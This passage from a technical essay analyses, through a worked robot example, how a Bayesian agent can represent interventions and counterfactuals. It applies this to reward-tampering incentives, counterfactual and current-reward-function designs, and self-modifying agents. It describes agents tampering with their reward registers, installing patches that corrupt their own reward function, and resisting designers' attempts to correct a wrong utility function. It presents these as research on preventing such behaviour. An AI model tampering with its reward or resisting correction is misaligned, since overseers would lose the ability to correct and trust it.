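The second row depends on F being idle. If the robot thinks the switch is equally likely to be idle or set to 1, a reward of 1 has probability 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.91. If it sees that reward but not the switch, its probability that the task is complete rises to 0.8 / 0.91, or about 0.88. The reward is weaker evidence because somebody may have imposed it. If the robot then learns that somebody did, the probability returns to 0.8.

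So the answer is also yes on the more demanding reading of the question. The robot can represent do(R = 1) as a conditional probability if its hypothesis includes the switch and the three assumptions. With the switch set to 1, working and tampering both earn a reward of 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer either.

### The same probabilities with the arrow reversed

Without the switch, the robot's probabilities do not determine what happens under do(R = 1). The task and the reward when the robot works are enough to show this. After summing over K, their joint distribution has three nonzero entries: 0.8 for a completed task with a reward, 0.02 for an incomplete task with a reward, and 0.18 for an incomplete task without one.

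One way to factorise it has an arrow from task to reward:

P(D = 1) = 0.8, P(R = 1 | D = 1) = 1, P(R = 1 | D = 0) = 0.1

Another has an arrow from reward to task:

P(R = 1) = 0.82, P(D = 1 | R = 1) ≈ 0.976, P(D = 1 | R = 0) = 0

Both factorisations multiply out to the same three entries, as the two for rain and wet pavement did, but they give different results under intervention. Applying do(R = 1) removes the factor for R from the first factorisation, leaving P(D = 1) = 0.8. It removes P(R) from the second, leaving P(D = 1 | R = 1) = 0.976. The second graph would suit a machine whose register holds a start command, where a 1 starts the work.

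Putting K back gives more ways to draw the graph. If the reward comes first and the task and the register both depend on it, do(R = 1) again gives 0.976. If the arrow from the register to the reward stays and only the arrow between task and reward is reversed, the graph needs an extra arrow from K to D to preserve the distribution, and do(R = 1) gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98. All these graphs give the same value for every probability the robot could compute by conditioning.

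Adding the switch removes the ambiguity. Let F be idle or set to 1 with equal probability:

| F | D | R | Task causes reward | Reward causes task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| idle | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| idle | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.488 |
| set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.012 |

The last two columns are different distributions, and they differ only in the rows where the switch is set. An agent that has one of these columns can compute P(D = 1 | F = set to 1) by adding and dividing, without a graph. It would also get the same answer if it redrew the arrows in any order that preserves the column.

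The choice between graphs can change a decision. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (Lattimore and Rohde, 2019) gives a table of 850 cases with two treatments, 0 and 1, and a further variable Z that is either 0 or 1. Overall, treatment 0 succeeds in 56 per cent of cases and treatment 1 in 54 per cent. But treatment 1 does better in both groups, succeeding in 50 per cent of cases against 25 where Z = 0, and in 90 per cent against 80 where Z = 1. The table fits two graphs perfectly. In one, Z influences both the treatment and the outcome, so the groups should be weighted by their size, and giving everyone treatment 1 would succeed in about 64 per cent of cases, against 44 for treatment 0. In the other, Z is a consequence of the treatment and nothing influences both treatment and outcome, so the overall figures are the right ones and treatment 0 is slightly better.

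### Is probability enough?

Pearl argues from cases like these. Lattimore and Rohde quote him as saying that everyday knowledge, such as the fact that mud does not cause rain, "cannot be expressed in the vocabulary of probability calculus". He is right for a fixed set of variables. No statement about the joint distribution of D and R expresses the fact that the reward does not cause the task, because the same distribution also fits a world in which the reward does cause the task.

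*Probabilistic Reasoning Across the Causal Hierarchy* defines three formal languages, for association, intervention and counterfactuals (what Bareinboim and colleagues call seeing, doing and imagining), each strictly more expressive than the last. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) uses an older slogan, "no causes in, no causes out", to sum up a related theorem, under which nobody can infer the effects of interventions from observational data without further assumptions.

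The switch variable comes from Pearl's own work. Dawid credits him with pioneering explicit intervention variables in 1993 and says he cannot see why Pearl largely abandoned them so soon. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995), Pearl instead marked a value set from outside with a check above the letter. Dawid argues that a causal Bayesian network in Pearl's sense means exactly the same as a network with a switch on every variable. He finds Pearl's usual drawings confusing because they leave out the switches and so look identical to drawings that express only independences.

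Lattimore and Rohde reach a similar conclusion by a different construction. They draw the original graph once for each recorded case and give each variable a parameter that governs how it depends on its parents. They then draw the graph once more for the situation after the intervention, fixing the chosen variable and removing the arrows into it. The two versions share every parameter except that of the fixed variable. The result is an ordinary probabilistic model, so one can use Bayes' rule to learn about the parameters from the records and make predictions about the new situation. They insist that the modeller state explicitly what the intervention changes and what it leaves alone.

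Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend the same kind of model, which they call a twin model, and describe the do-notation as "syntactic sugar", a convenient shorthand for it. Suppose the robot does not know how often it completes the task when it works, and starts with a uniform prior on that rate. An inspector then confirms that it has completed the task in three shifts out of three. Its expected completion rate is now (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. The twin model adds a fourth shift in which someone sets the reward to 1. The four shifts share the unknown rate, so the probability that the task is complete in the fourth is also 0.8. A single model with a switch gives the same answer once the rate is known, but the twin model shows more clearly how past data bear on an intervention that has never happened.

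Philosophers reached the distinction through a dispute about rational choice. Evidential decision theorists rate an act by what it is evidence for, and causal decision theorists rate it by what it causes. They disagree about Newcomb-like problems, where an act is a sign of a good outcome but doesn't cause it. Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of this debate is misplaced. They attribute it to the difference between conditioning on an event E and conditioning on a separate event I, an action to bring E about. For the robot, E is R = 1 and I is F = "set to 1", so the dispute is about which of two ordinary conditional probabilities to use.

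Stern's *The Chances of Choices* identifies a gap in that proposal. It arises when the agent has what Stern calls exotic evidence, which is evidence about something the agent regards as causally downstream. Suppose a perfectly reliable forecast tells the robot, before anyone touches the switch, that the register will read 1. Given the forecast, the task is complete with probability 0.976 if the switch stays idle and 0.8 if somebody sets it. An agent that cared about the task and chose F by comparing these numbers would leave the switch alone, although the switch has no effect on the task. The graph makes F independent of D only in the absence of such evidence. Hitchcock (2016) extends Glymour and Meek's approach to such cases, using examples with crystal balls and time travellers. A robot without such forecasts can usually disregard these cases, but they show that conditioning on F is equivalent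 to do(R = r) only if the agent is not also conditioning on the consequences of R.

*A Bayesian Reduction of Causation*, a forthcoming manuscript by Herrmann, Mohseni, Levinstein and Rushing, makes the most ambitious claim on the probabilistic side. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, describes it as reducing reasoning about interventions to probabilistic reasoning "over enriched variable spaces", which is also what F does for the robot. The abstract of a talk by Mohseni (2025), *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, claims a general reduction of this kind for structural causal models, in which every variable is a fixed function of its causes and some noise. It disputes the claim of Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard to have proved such a reduction impossible. The two claims need not conflict if the impossibility concerns the original variables and the reduction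 adds new ones, as the robot's example does.

### Where the causal assumptions come in

A sceptic could accept every calculation so far and reply that adding the node F introduced the causal content. Saying that F sets the reward from outside is a causal claim, and so is saying that F acts on nothing else. On this view, the modeller supplied the causal knowledge by hand, so the calculations don't show that probability alone is enough.

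The sceptic is right that the causal knowledge did not come from the distribution of D and R, which gives no reason to prefer the column in which the task causes the reward to the one in which the reward causes the task. Dawid, Lattimore and Rohde, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues all acknowledge that a model of this kind needs assumptions beyond the observed distribution. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to reduce causation to observed frequencies.

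It is much less of a problem for the question about the Bayesian agent, which is whether the agent can hold causal assumptions and reason with them. The three assumptions about F, once written down, are statements about probabilities. They say that F is independent of D and K given the action, and that any later variable depends on its parents in the same way whatever the value of F. If somebody renames F "colour" and its values "red", "green" and "blue", the robot still computes 0.8. It can also be unsure which assumptions are right. If it gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the task causes the reward and 0.1 to the reverse, the probability of a completed task after somebody sets the reward is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.976, or about 0.82. (Whether experience could improve on those weights is a separate matter.)

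However, renaming removes information that the arithmetic cannot replace, because a reader uses the label "set to 1" to identify which events in the world the variable stands for. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) ask when a decision-maker is justified in treating a real action as an idealised intervention in a causal model. They begin with models that only map actions to distributions over outcomes, much as an environment hypothesis does, and look for symmetries that would justify treating those actions as interventions.

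Circularity is also a danger, and is a theme of *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025). Suppose the designer counts an event as setting the reward only if it leaves the task undisturbed. Then the prediction that the probability of completing the task stays at 0.8 cannot fail, because any event that contradicted it would not count. To make the prediction testable, the designer has to name the event first, for example "the engineer writes a 1 to the register during the shift", and then check whether the robot still completes the task 80 per cent of the time.

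### What counts as extending the agent model

Adding F does not extend the formalism, because the definition of a Bayesian agent allows an environment hypothesis to use hidden variables. K entered the robot's model in the same way. The assumptions about F do not extend the formalism either. They are part of one hypothesis, like the assumption that tampering jams the register 95 per cent of the time, and such assumptions normally belong in the agent's prior.

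The ordinary agent model can represent do(R = 1) without a new operator, which would be an extension of the model. *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities* (Hausman 2010) distinguishes conditioning, which takes the probability distribution as given, from intervening, which changes it. The do-operator is a rule for making that change. With the switch in place, the larger distribution never changes, and the robot only conditions on part of it.

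In its barest form, however, an environment hypothesis is only a table of percept probabilities for each sequence of actions, and two hypotheses with the same table are the same hypothesis. "Task causes reward" and "reward causes task" could then become indistinguishable. If the robot observes only R, both predict a reward with probability 0.91, and they differ only about a task it never sees. An agent that stores only percept probabilities cannot represent that difference. To do so, it needs hypotheses that specify their hidden variables, or percepts that reveal the task and the switch.

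The do-operator is still useful because, with one causal graph, it covers interventions on any variable, whereas the probabilistic version needs a switch for each variable that somebody might set. If D, K and R each had a switch with three values, the robot's model would have to describe 27 regimes. Most of that description follows from the missing arrows, but it is still more to write down. Lattimore and Rohde concede this in a shorter paper, *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019), which calls a single joint model "more cumbersome and computationally expensive" unless the modeller borrows shortcuts from the do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for simplifying expressions that contain do. Pearl's notation is therefore better for asking many causal questions about one graph, but an agent that has to represent only one intervention on its reward doesn't need it.

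### Taking a high reward for an imposed one

The most likely error at this step is to leave out the switch, condition on R = 1 and call the result an intervention. A designer who did this would wrongly conclude that writing a 1 to the register raises the chance of a completed task from 80 per cent to almost 98. The same mistake is easier to notice with R = 0, because clearing the register would appear to undo a task that the robot had already finished.

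One can check for this error by setting the reward and comparing the probability of every variable upstream of it with its earlier value. The probabilities of D and K should not change. A robot that works is a better test case than one that tampers. If the robot tampers, the task is incomplete, so the probability of D stays at 0 under both the right calculation and the wrong one, and the only sign of the error is a small shift in the probability of K, from 0.95 to 1.

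A model that includes the switch can still give the wrong answer if the modeller conditions on the reward but not on F. When the switch is idle half the time, this mistake gives the 0.88 found earlier, which is the right answer for a robot that has seen a reward and does not know where it came from. The error shrinks as overrides become more common. If somebody sets the reward to 1 in nine shifts out of ten, the faulty calculation gives about 0.815, which is close enough to the correct 0.8 that the error is easy to miss.

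## Recovering the incentive verdicts of causal influence diagrams

On the remaining reading, the question is whether the robot has an incentive to tamper. *Agent Incentives* defines this incentive by comparing two expected rewards. One is for a situation that can never occur, in which the robot tampers but its register behaves as if the robot were working. An ordinary Bayesian network can represent that situation, but doing so requires stronger assumptions than representing an intervention does.

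### The definition and the graphical test

Let X be a variable, U the agent's total utility, and c the decision context, meaning whatever the agent observes before it chooses. Write X_a′ for the value X would take if the agent's action were a′, and U(X_a′) for the utility that would result if X took that value while the action itself stayed the same. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

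E[ U(X_a′) | c, π* ] ≠ E[ U | c, π* ]

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), one of two preprints behind *Agent Incentives*, specifies which c and a′ count. For each optimal policy, the two sides must differ for at least one context c that can arise and at least one alternative action a′.

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains the idea by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. The agent has the incentive if the first copy affects its utility.

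In the other preprint, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) asked only whether the agent would gain from being able to set X directly. Carey and colleagues object that this definition counts events the agent cannot bring about. Under it, a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. The robot would likewise gain from holding the switch variable F at "set to 1", because its reward would then be certain. But neither of the robot's actions affects F, so it has no instrumental control incentive on F.

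A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. A missing path rules the incentive out because the two expected utilities are then equal whatever the probabilities are. If there is no path from the decision to X, X_a′ always equals X, and if there is no path from X to a utility node, changing X does not change utility.

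When a path is present, the theorem guarantees only that some set of probabilities on the same graph would produce the incentive. The robot's graph has the path A → K → R, but the incentive is absent under the earlier hypothesis that tampering has no effect on the register. The best action is then to work, for an expected reward of 0.82. Holding the register at the value it would have had under tampering leaves the expected reward at 0.82, because the register sticks one time in ten either way. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar exception, in which an agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function because the function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

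The theorem also covers only a single decision, while a Bayesian agent usually makes many. We can treat the agent's whole policy as one decision, which suits the earlier definition of value. But then, as *Incentives from a causal perspective* notes, we can no longer say which step the incentive belongs to.

### Holding the register at its value under work

Now return to the robot that is certain tampering works. Its best action is to tamper, for an expected reward of 0.95. Keep that action's effect on the task, but give the register the value it would have had if the robot had worked:

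E[ R(K_work) | tamper ] = 1 − P(D_tamper = 0 and K_work = 0) = 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10

Since 0.10 differs from 0.95, the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the register. The gap of 0.85 is the size of the natural indirect effect, the part of an action's effect that runs through a particular variable.

The multiplication assumes that the chance factors behind the task are independent of those behind the register, even when the two belong to different actions. *Agent Incentives* requires this by making each variable a fixed function of its parents and its own noise variable, with all noise variables mutually independent. The assumption does not affect the answer for the register, because tampering always leaves the task undone, so D_tamper involves no chance.

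For the task, however, the verdict depends on the assumption. Suppose the robot tampers and the task takes the value it would have had under work. With independent noise, the expected reward is 1 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99. This differs from 0.95, so the robot has an incentive on the task too, even though its best action is to abandon the task.

Suppose that the robot's battery is low in one shift out of twenty. A low battery would prevent the robot from finishing the task, and is the only thing that makes tampering fail. Accidental sticking does not depend on the battery, and other mishaps raise the failure rate to the usual 20 per cent when the robot works. Every number in the robot's original table is still correct. But whenever tampering fails, the task would have failed as well, so the expected reward stays at 0.95 and the incentive on the task disappears. A modeller who knew about the battery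 would add it to the graph as a common cause of D and K, but nobody could tell from the table alone that it was missing.

The incentive on the task also shows that the definition does not predict behaviour, and the same can happen with the register. The robot that gives equal weight to its two hypotheses works, because it expects a reward of 0.82 from working and only 0.525 from tampering. If it worked while the register took the value it has under tampering, its expected reward would rise to 1 − 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.905. The robot therefore has an incentive on the register but leaves it alone, though it would tamper if it could do so without giving up the task.

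Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a different test, which *Incentives from a causal perspective* also describes. They ask whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. For the robot that is certain tampering works, the answers separate the register from the task:

- If the register stuck one time in ten whatever the robot did, working would earn 0.82 and tampering 0.10, so the robot would switch to working.
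- If the task were complete with probability 0.8 whatever the robot did, working would earn 0.82 and tampering 0.99, so it would still tamper.

For the robot with equal weights, the answers are reversed. It would still work if it could not influence the register. If it could not influence the task, it would switch to tampering, which would earn 0.905 against 0.82 for working. This test gives the same graphical condition but seems to better predict what an agent will do. The definition in *Agent Incentives* is more cautious because it also flags an agent that would tamper if the penalty for tampering were smaller.

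### What the probabilities for each action leave out

The robot needs only the numbers 0.82 and 0.95 to choose its action, but an analyst can't derive the incentive from them. Suppose a lamp on the robot lights whenever the robot tampers and never when the robot works. In one version, the lamp's circuit jams the register, so the path is A → lamp → K → R. In the other, the lamp and the register respond separately to the action. Both versions give the same probabilities for the lamp, the task, the register and the reward, whatever policy the robot follows. Keeping the lamp off while the robot tampers would cut the expected reward to 0.10 in the first version and leave it at 0.95 in the second. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* uses a pair of diagrams with this structure to show that the joint distributions under every policy do not determine the incentive verdict.

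A switch variable on the lamp would distinguish the two versions, as it did for the direction of the arrow between task and reward. But the definition also requires K_work, the value the register would have had in this particular shift if the robot had worked, and a switch alone does not provide that. The intervention do(K = 0) sets the register to a value chosen in advance, whereas K_work may vary from one shift to the next. K_work is a counterfactual, and conditional probabilities for the observed variables do not generally determine counterfactuals.

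Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, illustrate the problem with a party. Bob attends 90 per cent of the time when Ann attends, and stays away 90 per cent of the time when she stays away. One evening both are absent. Would Bob have come if Ann had? If he misses parties that Ann attends only because he is sometimes ill or busy, the probability is 90 per cent. Suppose instead that he misses them only because he is sometimes angry with Ann and then does the opposite of what she does. He stayed away when she did, so he was not angry that evening, and the probability that he would have come is 100 per cent.

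Their solution is to describe the noise by how the variable would respond to each value of its causes. The robot's register has four possible responses, and many different weightings of them fit the table. Here are the two extremes:

| How the register would respond in a given shift | First mechanism | Second mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| never sticks | 0.05 | 0 |
| sticks only if the robot tampers | 0.85 | 0.90 |
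| sticks only if the robot works | 0 | 0.05 |
| sticks either way | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both columns, the register sticks with probability 0.95 if the robot tampers and 0.1 if it works. Suppose the robot tampers and the register does not stick. If the robot had worked instead, the register would certainly not have stuck under the first mechanism and certainly would have under the second. Mixtures of the two mechanisms give every probability in between, so the table does not constrain this counterfactual probability.

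The incentive on the register is the same under both mechanisms, because it depends on the average of K_work over all shifts, which is 0.1 in each case. Reaching that verdict therefore requires the graph and the independence of the noise, but not the exact mechanism. The exact mechanism matters to an agent that observes how a shift went and then asks how the same shift would have gone otherwise.

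### Twin networks

A twin network turns such a question into an ordinary query about a larger Bayesian network. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes the method and credits it to work by Balke and Pearl from 1994. The method duplicates the model, then connects each duplicated variable to the noise variable of its original. The two copies can have different actions, but the same chance factors affect both.

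The incentive on the register needs only part of the duplicate. Let A′ be a second action, K′ the register's value under it, and R′ the reward that results from the actual task and the duplicated register:

| Variable | Depends on |
|---|---|
| D (task complete) | A, noise of D |
| K (register stuck) | A, noise of K |
| K′ (register under the other action) | A′, noise of K |
| R (actual reward) | D, K |
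| R′ (reward with the register held) | D, K′ |

The quantity in the definition is now P(R′ = 1 | A = tamper, A′ = work), which equals 0.10. If A′ is fixed at "work", K′ and the noise variables are ordinary hidden variables, so an environment hypothesis can contain them. On this reading too, a Bayesian agent can therefore compute the incentive by conditioning, provided its hypothesis includes the duplicate and the right assumptions.

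Standard algorithms can do the calculation, even with the duplicate. The computation needed for exact inference can grow exponentially with a network's treewidth, which measures how far its graph is from being a tree. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) shows that a twin network's treewidth is at most one more than twice the original network's. A counterfactual about a simple model therefore stays manageable, but doubling the treewidth can require much more computation if the original treewidth was already high.

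The assumptions are harder to defend. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026), a paper on probabilistic logic programming, criticises twin networks for relying on a "strong and untestable cross-world assumption" that all the noise variables are independent. This is hard to test in the low battery example because nobody can watch the robot work and tamper in the same shift, so no record of shifts contains both D_work and K_tamper. An engineer could still find evidence about the battery by examining the machine, but more data on the four original variables would not help.

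The duplicate also shares more with the original than it did in the twin model of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, in the earlier inspector example. In that example, the fourth shift had the same unknown completion rate as the first three but its own luck. A counterfactual reruns the same shift, so the copies must share the luck as well as the rate.

A modeller who mistakenly gives K′ fresh noise still gets 0.10 for the incentive, so that calculation will not reveal the error. Setting both actions to "tamper" will reveal it. The copies are then identical, so the two registers should always agree. With fresh noise, they agree only when both stick or neither does, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

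### An agent that maximises a counterfactual reward

An outside analyst can work out the incentive without the robot ever considering a counterfactual. Other designs require the agent itself to do so. In one of them, which Everitt and colleagues call counterfactual RF (for "reward function"), the agent evaluates what it actually does with the reward function that would have been running if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. At each step it counts

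R(sₜ; f̃ₜ)

where sₜ is the actual state and f̃ₜ is the reward function at time t in a duplicate world where the safe policy chose the actions. Everitt and colleagues represent this with a twin network.

R′ is a small version of the same objective, with "work" as the safe policy and the register as the part of the reward process that the agent might corrupt. A robot that maximised R′ would expect 0.82 from working and 0.10 from tampering, so it would work. It would have no incentive to control the actual register, because there is no path from K to R′. Using R′ as the agent's objective therefore removes the incentive to tamper that R′ was used to reveal.

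*Agent Incentives* describes a related redesign for a system that recommends posts. A system rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more. The redesign instead rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. This removes the incentive to change opinions, provided the predictions are about the original user and exclude the effects of posts read since.

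Everitt and colleagues illustrate counterfactual RF in their gridworld of rocks and diamonds. The reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first. Visiting the user corrects it, while stepping on one special tile flips the sign of the reward for rocks and stepping on another flips the sign for diamonds. An optimal standard agent makes both rewards positive and collects everything. The counterfactual agent has a safe policy of going to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it predicts that the safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

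The guarantee holds only if the actual reward function does not directly affect the state of the world or carry information about how that state will change, and if the reward at each step depends only on the state at that step. The agent's only possible instrumental goal for its actual reward function is then to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. That can still be a problem because, as Everitt and colleagues note, an agent with an incentive to learn might forcefully interrogate the user. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. The agent can learn what would have happened only if the user's corrections come from stable mechanisms that work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

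Like the standard agent, the agent in this design still represents its beliefs as an ordinary probability distribution over hidden variables, but it no longer maximises the reward in its percepts. In a shift when the robot tampers, no sensor can measure R′, so the robot has to estimate it from its own model.

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that learns the intended reward function f* directly, by treating it as a hidden variable and the user's words and actions as evidence about it. This is closer to ordinary Bayesian inference. But the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from data how the evidence relates to f*. The designer has to specify that relationship, and the agent's conclusions are very sensitive to it.

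Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, translates this kind of model into the language of histories and environments used to describe Bayesian agents. In his formalism, an environment μ produces observations, and a rule ρ assigns a probability to each reward function after each history. The diagrams of Everitt and colleagues split observations into states, which the reward function scores, and data, which are evidence about the right reward function. Armstrong matches ρ with the agent's rule for inferring a reward function from the data. He matches μ with their environment and the user's true reward function taken together, because from the agent's side that function "is essentially part of μ".

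He calls the translation informal, but it supports the approach taken so far, which treats the components of the reward process as hidden parts of the environment.

Counterfactuals do matter in one part of the comparison. Both formalisms have a notion of an "uninfluenceable" learning process, in which the agent cannot steer what it learns about the reward. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Carey guessed that being uninfluenceable is similar to having no effect in any individual case, whereas the related notion of riggability concerns the average effect. An agent can find an average effect by comparing probabilities under different actions, but to find an individual effect it also needs to know about the noise, as the two mechanisms for the register show.

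### The missing label

None of this gives the agent a definition of tampering, which still depends on what the designer intended. Everitt and colleagues therefore hold that reward-function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP" (Markov decision process). Their own model represents the intended conditions as the state-action pairs for which the designer expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually. In the gridworld, the conditions are that the agent does not avoid the user or step on the special tiles. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by causing such a condition to fail.

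The standard model does not lack a causal operator. A version of the robot's example with the same numbers but a different story shows why. In this version, K = 1 means that the robot has cleared a blocked corridor, a second job that the designer wants just as much as the first. The register is supposed to read 1 if at least one job is done. The action previously called "tamper" now abandons the first job and completes the second with probability 0.95.

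The graph, the table and the noise are the same as before, so the incentive on K is also the same, with expected rewards of 0.95 and 0.10. Every intervention and every counterfactual has the same result in both stories. They differ only in what the designer intended, so no causal operator could distinguish the first, where the robot corrupts its reward, from the second, where it does what the designer wanted.

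The ordinary model can represent this information if a designer supplies it. The designer can add a variable, r*, for the intended reward and set it equal to D in the first story and to R in the second. In the first story, the probability of a reward the designer did not intend is then 0.02 if the robot works and 0.95 if it tampers. In the second story, the probability is zero for both actions.

The robot can't work out the right definition of r* from its rewards, because they have the same probabilities in both stories. An engineer who doubts that the task causes the reward can set the register by hand and see whether the task changes. Someone who doubts that r* should equal D has to find out what the designer wanted.

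## Modelling changes to the agent's own later choices

So far the robot's actions have affected its task and its register, but not how it chooses. An action could also alter the program that will make its later choices. The ordinary definition of a Bayesian agent doesn't allow for this, because a policy's value is calculated on the assumption that the agent will follow that policy at every step. Representing such a change properly requires extending the model.

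Suppose the robot works two shifts, its reward function gives 1 for each completed task, and the register no longer sticks by accident. Before the first shift, the robot can install a patch that speeds up its arm, which raises the chance of completing the first task from 0.8 to 0.85. The patch also replaces the reward function with one that gives every outcome a 1. A robot with that function has no reason to work, so assume it stands idle in the second shift. The robot then completes 0.85 tasks on average with the patch and 1.6 without it.

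### Policies as variables

Everitt and Hutter handle such cases by adding a node πₜ for the agent's policy at each step. This policy specifies the agent's response to every possible history, so ordinary learning does not change it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms that revise their estimates of each action's value as they gain experience. Their behaviour in a given situation changes over time, but the rule that maps whole histories to actions stays the same. A patch or a damaged circuit would change that rule, and therefore πₜ.

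Two sets of probabilities connect the new nodes to the rest of the model:

- P(πₜ₊₁ | πₜ, sₜ, aₜ), the policy-corruption probabilities, which describe how states and actions alter the policy
- P(aₜ | hₜ, πₜ) = πₜ(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of each action under the policy then in force

A model with policy nodes assigns probabilities to actions, whereas the ordinary model takes every action as an input. The agent supplies only its present policy, and the model predicts all the actions that follow.

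There are now two ways to evaluate a policy π at step t. The intervention do(πₜ = π) sets the policy now and lets later events change it. The intervention do(πₜ:∞ = π) sets it now and for ever, whatever happens. If u is the agent's total utility, the corresponding values are

V_aware(π) = E[ u | do(πₜ = π) ]

V_unaware(π) = E[ u | do(πₜ:∞ = π) ]

Everitt and Hutter call these "self-corruption aware" and "self-corruption unaware". If u is the number of completed tasks, the policy "install the patch, then work both shifts" has an unaware value of 0.85 + 0.8 = 1.65, more than the 1.6 from working without the patch. Its aware value is only 0.85, because the patched robot will not carry out the second half of the plan.

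The ordinary definition of value matches the unaware one. Written as a sum over histories, it contains a factor π(aₖ | hₖ) for every step k, with the same π each time. Using this definition in the larger model means replacing the probabilities that govern later policies with π. So do(π), which was optional in the ordinary model, is a substantial intervention in the larger one, and one that no one will carry out.

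### Why only the aware value protects goals

Suppose a policy would earn the most utility if the agent always followed it, but one of its actions replaces the agent's utility function. The replacement doesn't lower the unaware value, which is calculated as if the agent will keep following the policy. The aware value falls if the agent knows that its later self will pursue the new goal, because that later self will usually earn less utility under the old function. Everitt and Hutter assume here that the utility function neither rewards nor punishes changes to itself, so any reason to avoid a change must come from its consequences.

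Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. In their model, each action has an outward part, which affects the world, and an inward part, which selects the next policy. They assume that beliefs and utilities depend on the outward parts and the percepts but not on the record of inward changes. Two policies that differ only in the successor they install at one step then have the same unaware value, because the formula assumes that the original policy chooses every later action, whichever successor is installed. The agent might therefore install any successor.

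Under the aware value, an optimal agent rejects any successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so switching to such a successor yields strictly lower expected utility than keeping the old policy. The same argument applies at each step, so every policy the agent actually switches to remains optimal by its original utility function. A successor may still behave badly in situations that the agent will never reach.

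The guarantee protects whatever goal the agent starts with. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that if the designers specified the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also switch off its own exploration, or a learning process that would have changed its goal.

### Scoring the future with the current reward function

Foreseeing future changes isn't enough to make a standard reinforcement-learning agent protect its reward function. Its utility is the sum of the rewards it receives, whichever function produces them, so it has a reason to preserve its disposition to maximise reward but not the function that computes the reward. The patched robot receives 1 in each shift, for a total of 2, while the unpatched robot expects 1.6. The standard robot therefore installs the patch, even if it correctly predicts that it will then stand idle.

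Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007 for his Gödel machine, an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code. The agent simulates possible futures and scores them with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation (RF for "reward function"). As before, fₜ is the reward function running at time t. An agent deciding at time k optimises the sum of R(sₜ; fₖ) over future steps instead of the standard sum of R(sₜ; fₜ).

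In the original one-shift example, the register is not yet stuck when the robot chooses, so the current reward function gives 1 only for a completed task. Under this function, working scores 0.8 and tampering scores 0, so the robot now works. The expected received reward was higher for tampering, at 0.95 compared with 0.82 for working.

This result holds only if a stuck register counts as a change to the reward function. If the fault were instead in a sensor feeding an unchanged function, the current function would be applied to the same false reading, and the scores would return to 0.82 and 0.95. Everitt and Hutter accordingly say that the method removes the incentive to corrupt the reward function or the signal, but not the incentive to corrupt observations. The method also seems to require an agent with an explicit model of its environment. An agent that only learns how much reward to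 expect from each action has no obvious way to separate what will happen from how the current function would score it.

A current-RF agent can use either the aware or the unaware value. Everitt and colleagues now call the two variants "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time inconsistency, the tendency of an agent with changing goals to undo its earlier work. Applied to the patch, the possibilities are:

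| Robot | Score without the patch | Score with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (received rewards) | 1.6 | 2 |
| Current-RF, unaware | 1.6 | 1.65 |
| Current-RF, aware | 1.6 | 0.85 |

Only the aware current-RF robot refuses the patch. The unaware one accepts it to get the faster arm and gives no weight to losing the second shift.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues' gridworld of rocks and diamonds shows that refusing changes is not always what a designer wants. With a reward function that can change, the reward at each step is

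rₜ = θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

where each θ is either +1 or −1. As before, both signs start the wrong way round, the user's tile corrects them, and two other tiles each flip one.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, the agent can push any of them into the goal area, and it has plenty of time. The three agents then end up as follows:

| Agent | Final signs | Goal area | Received reward per step | Intended reward per step |
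|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | rocks +1, diamonds +1 | both rocks and the diamond | 3 | −1 |
| Current-RF, aware | rocks +1, diamonds −1 | both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current-RF, unaware | rocks −1, diamonds +1 | the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The standard agent decides by comparing the rewards it would receive. Flipping the diamond sign takes a few steps and then increases the agent's reward for the rest of the episode. The detour might not be worthwhile if very little time is left.

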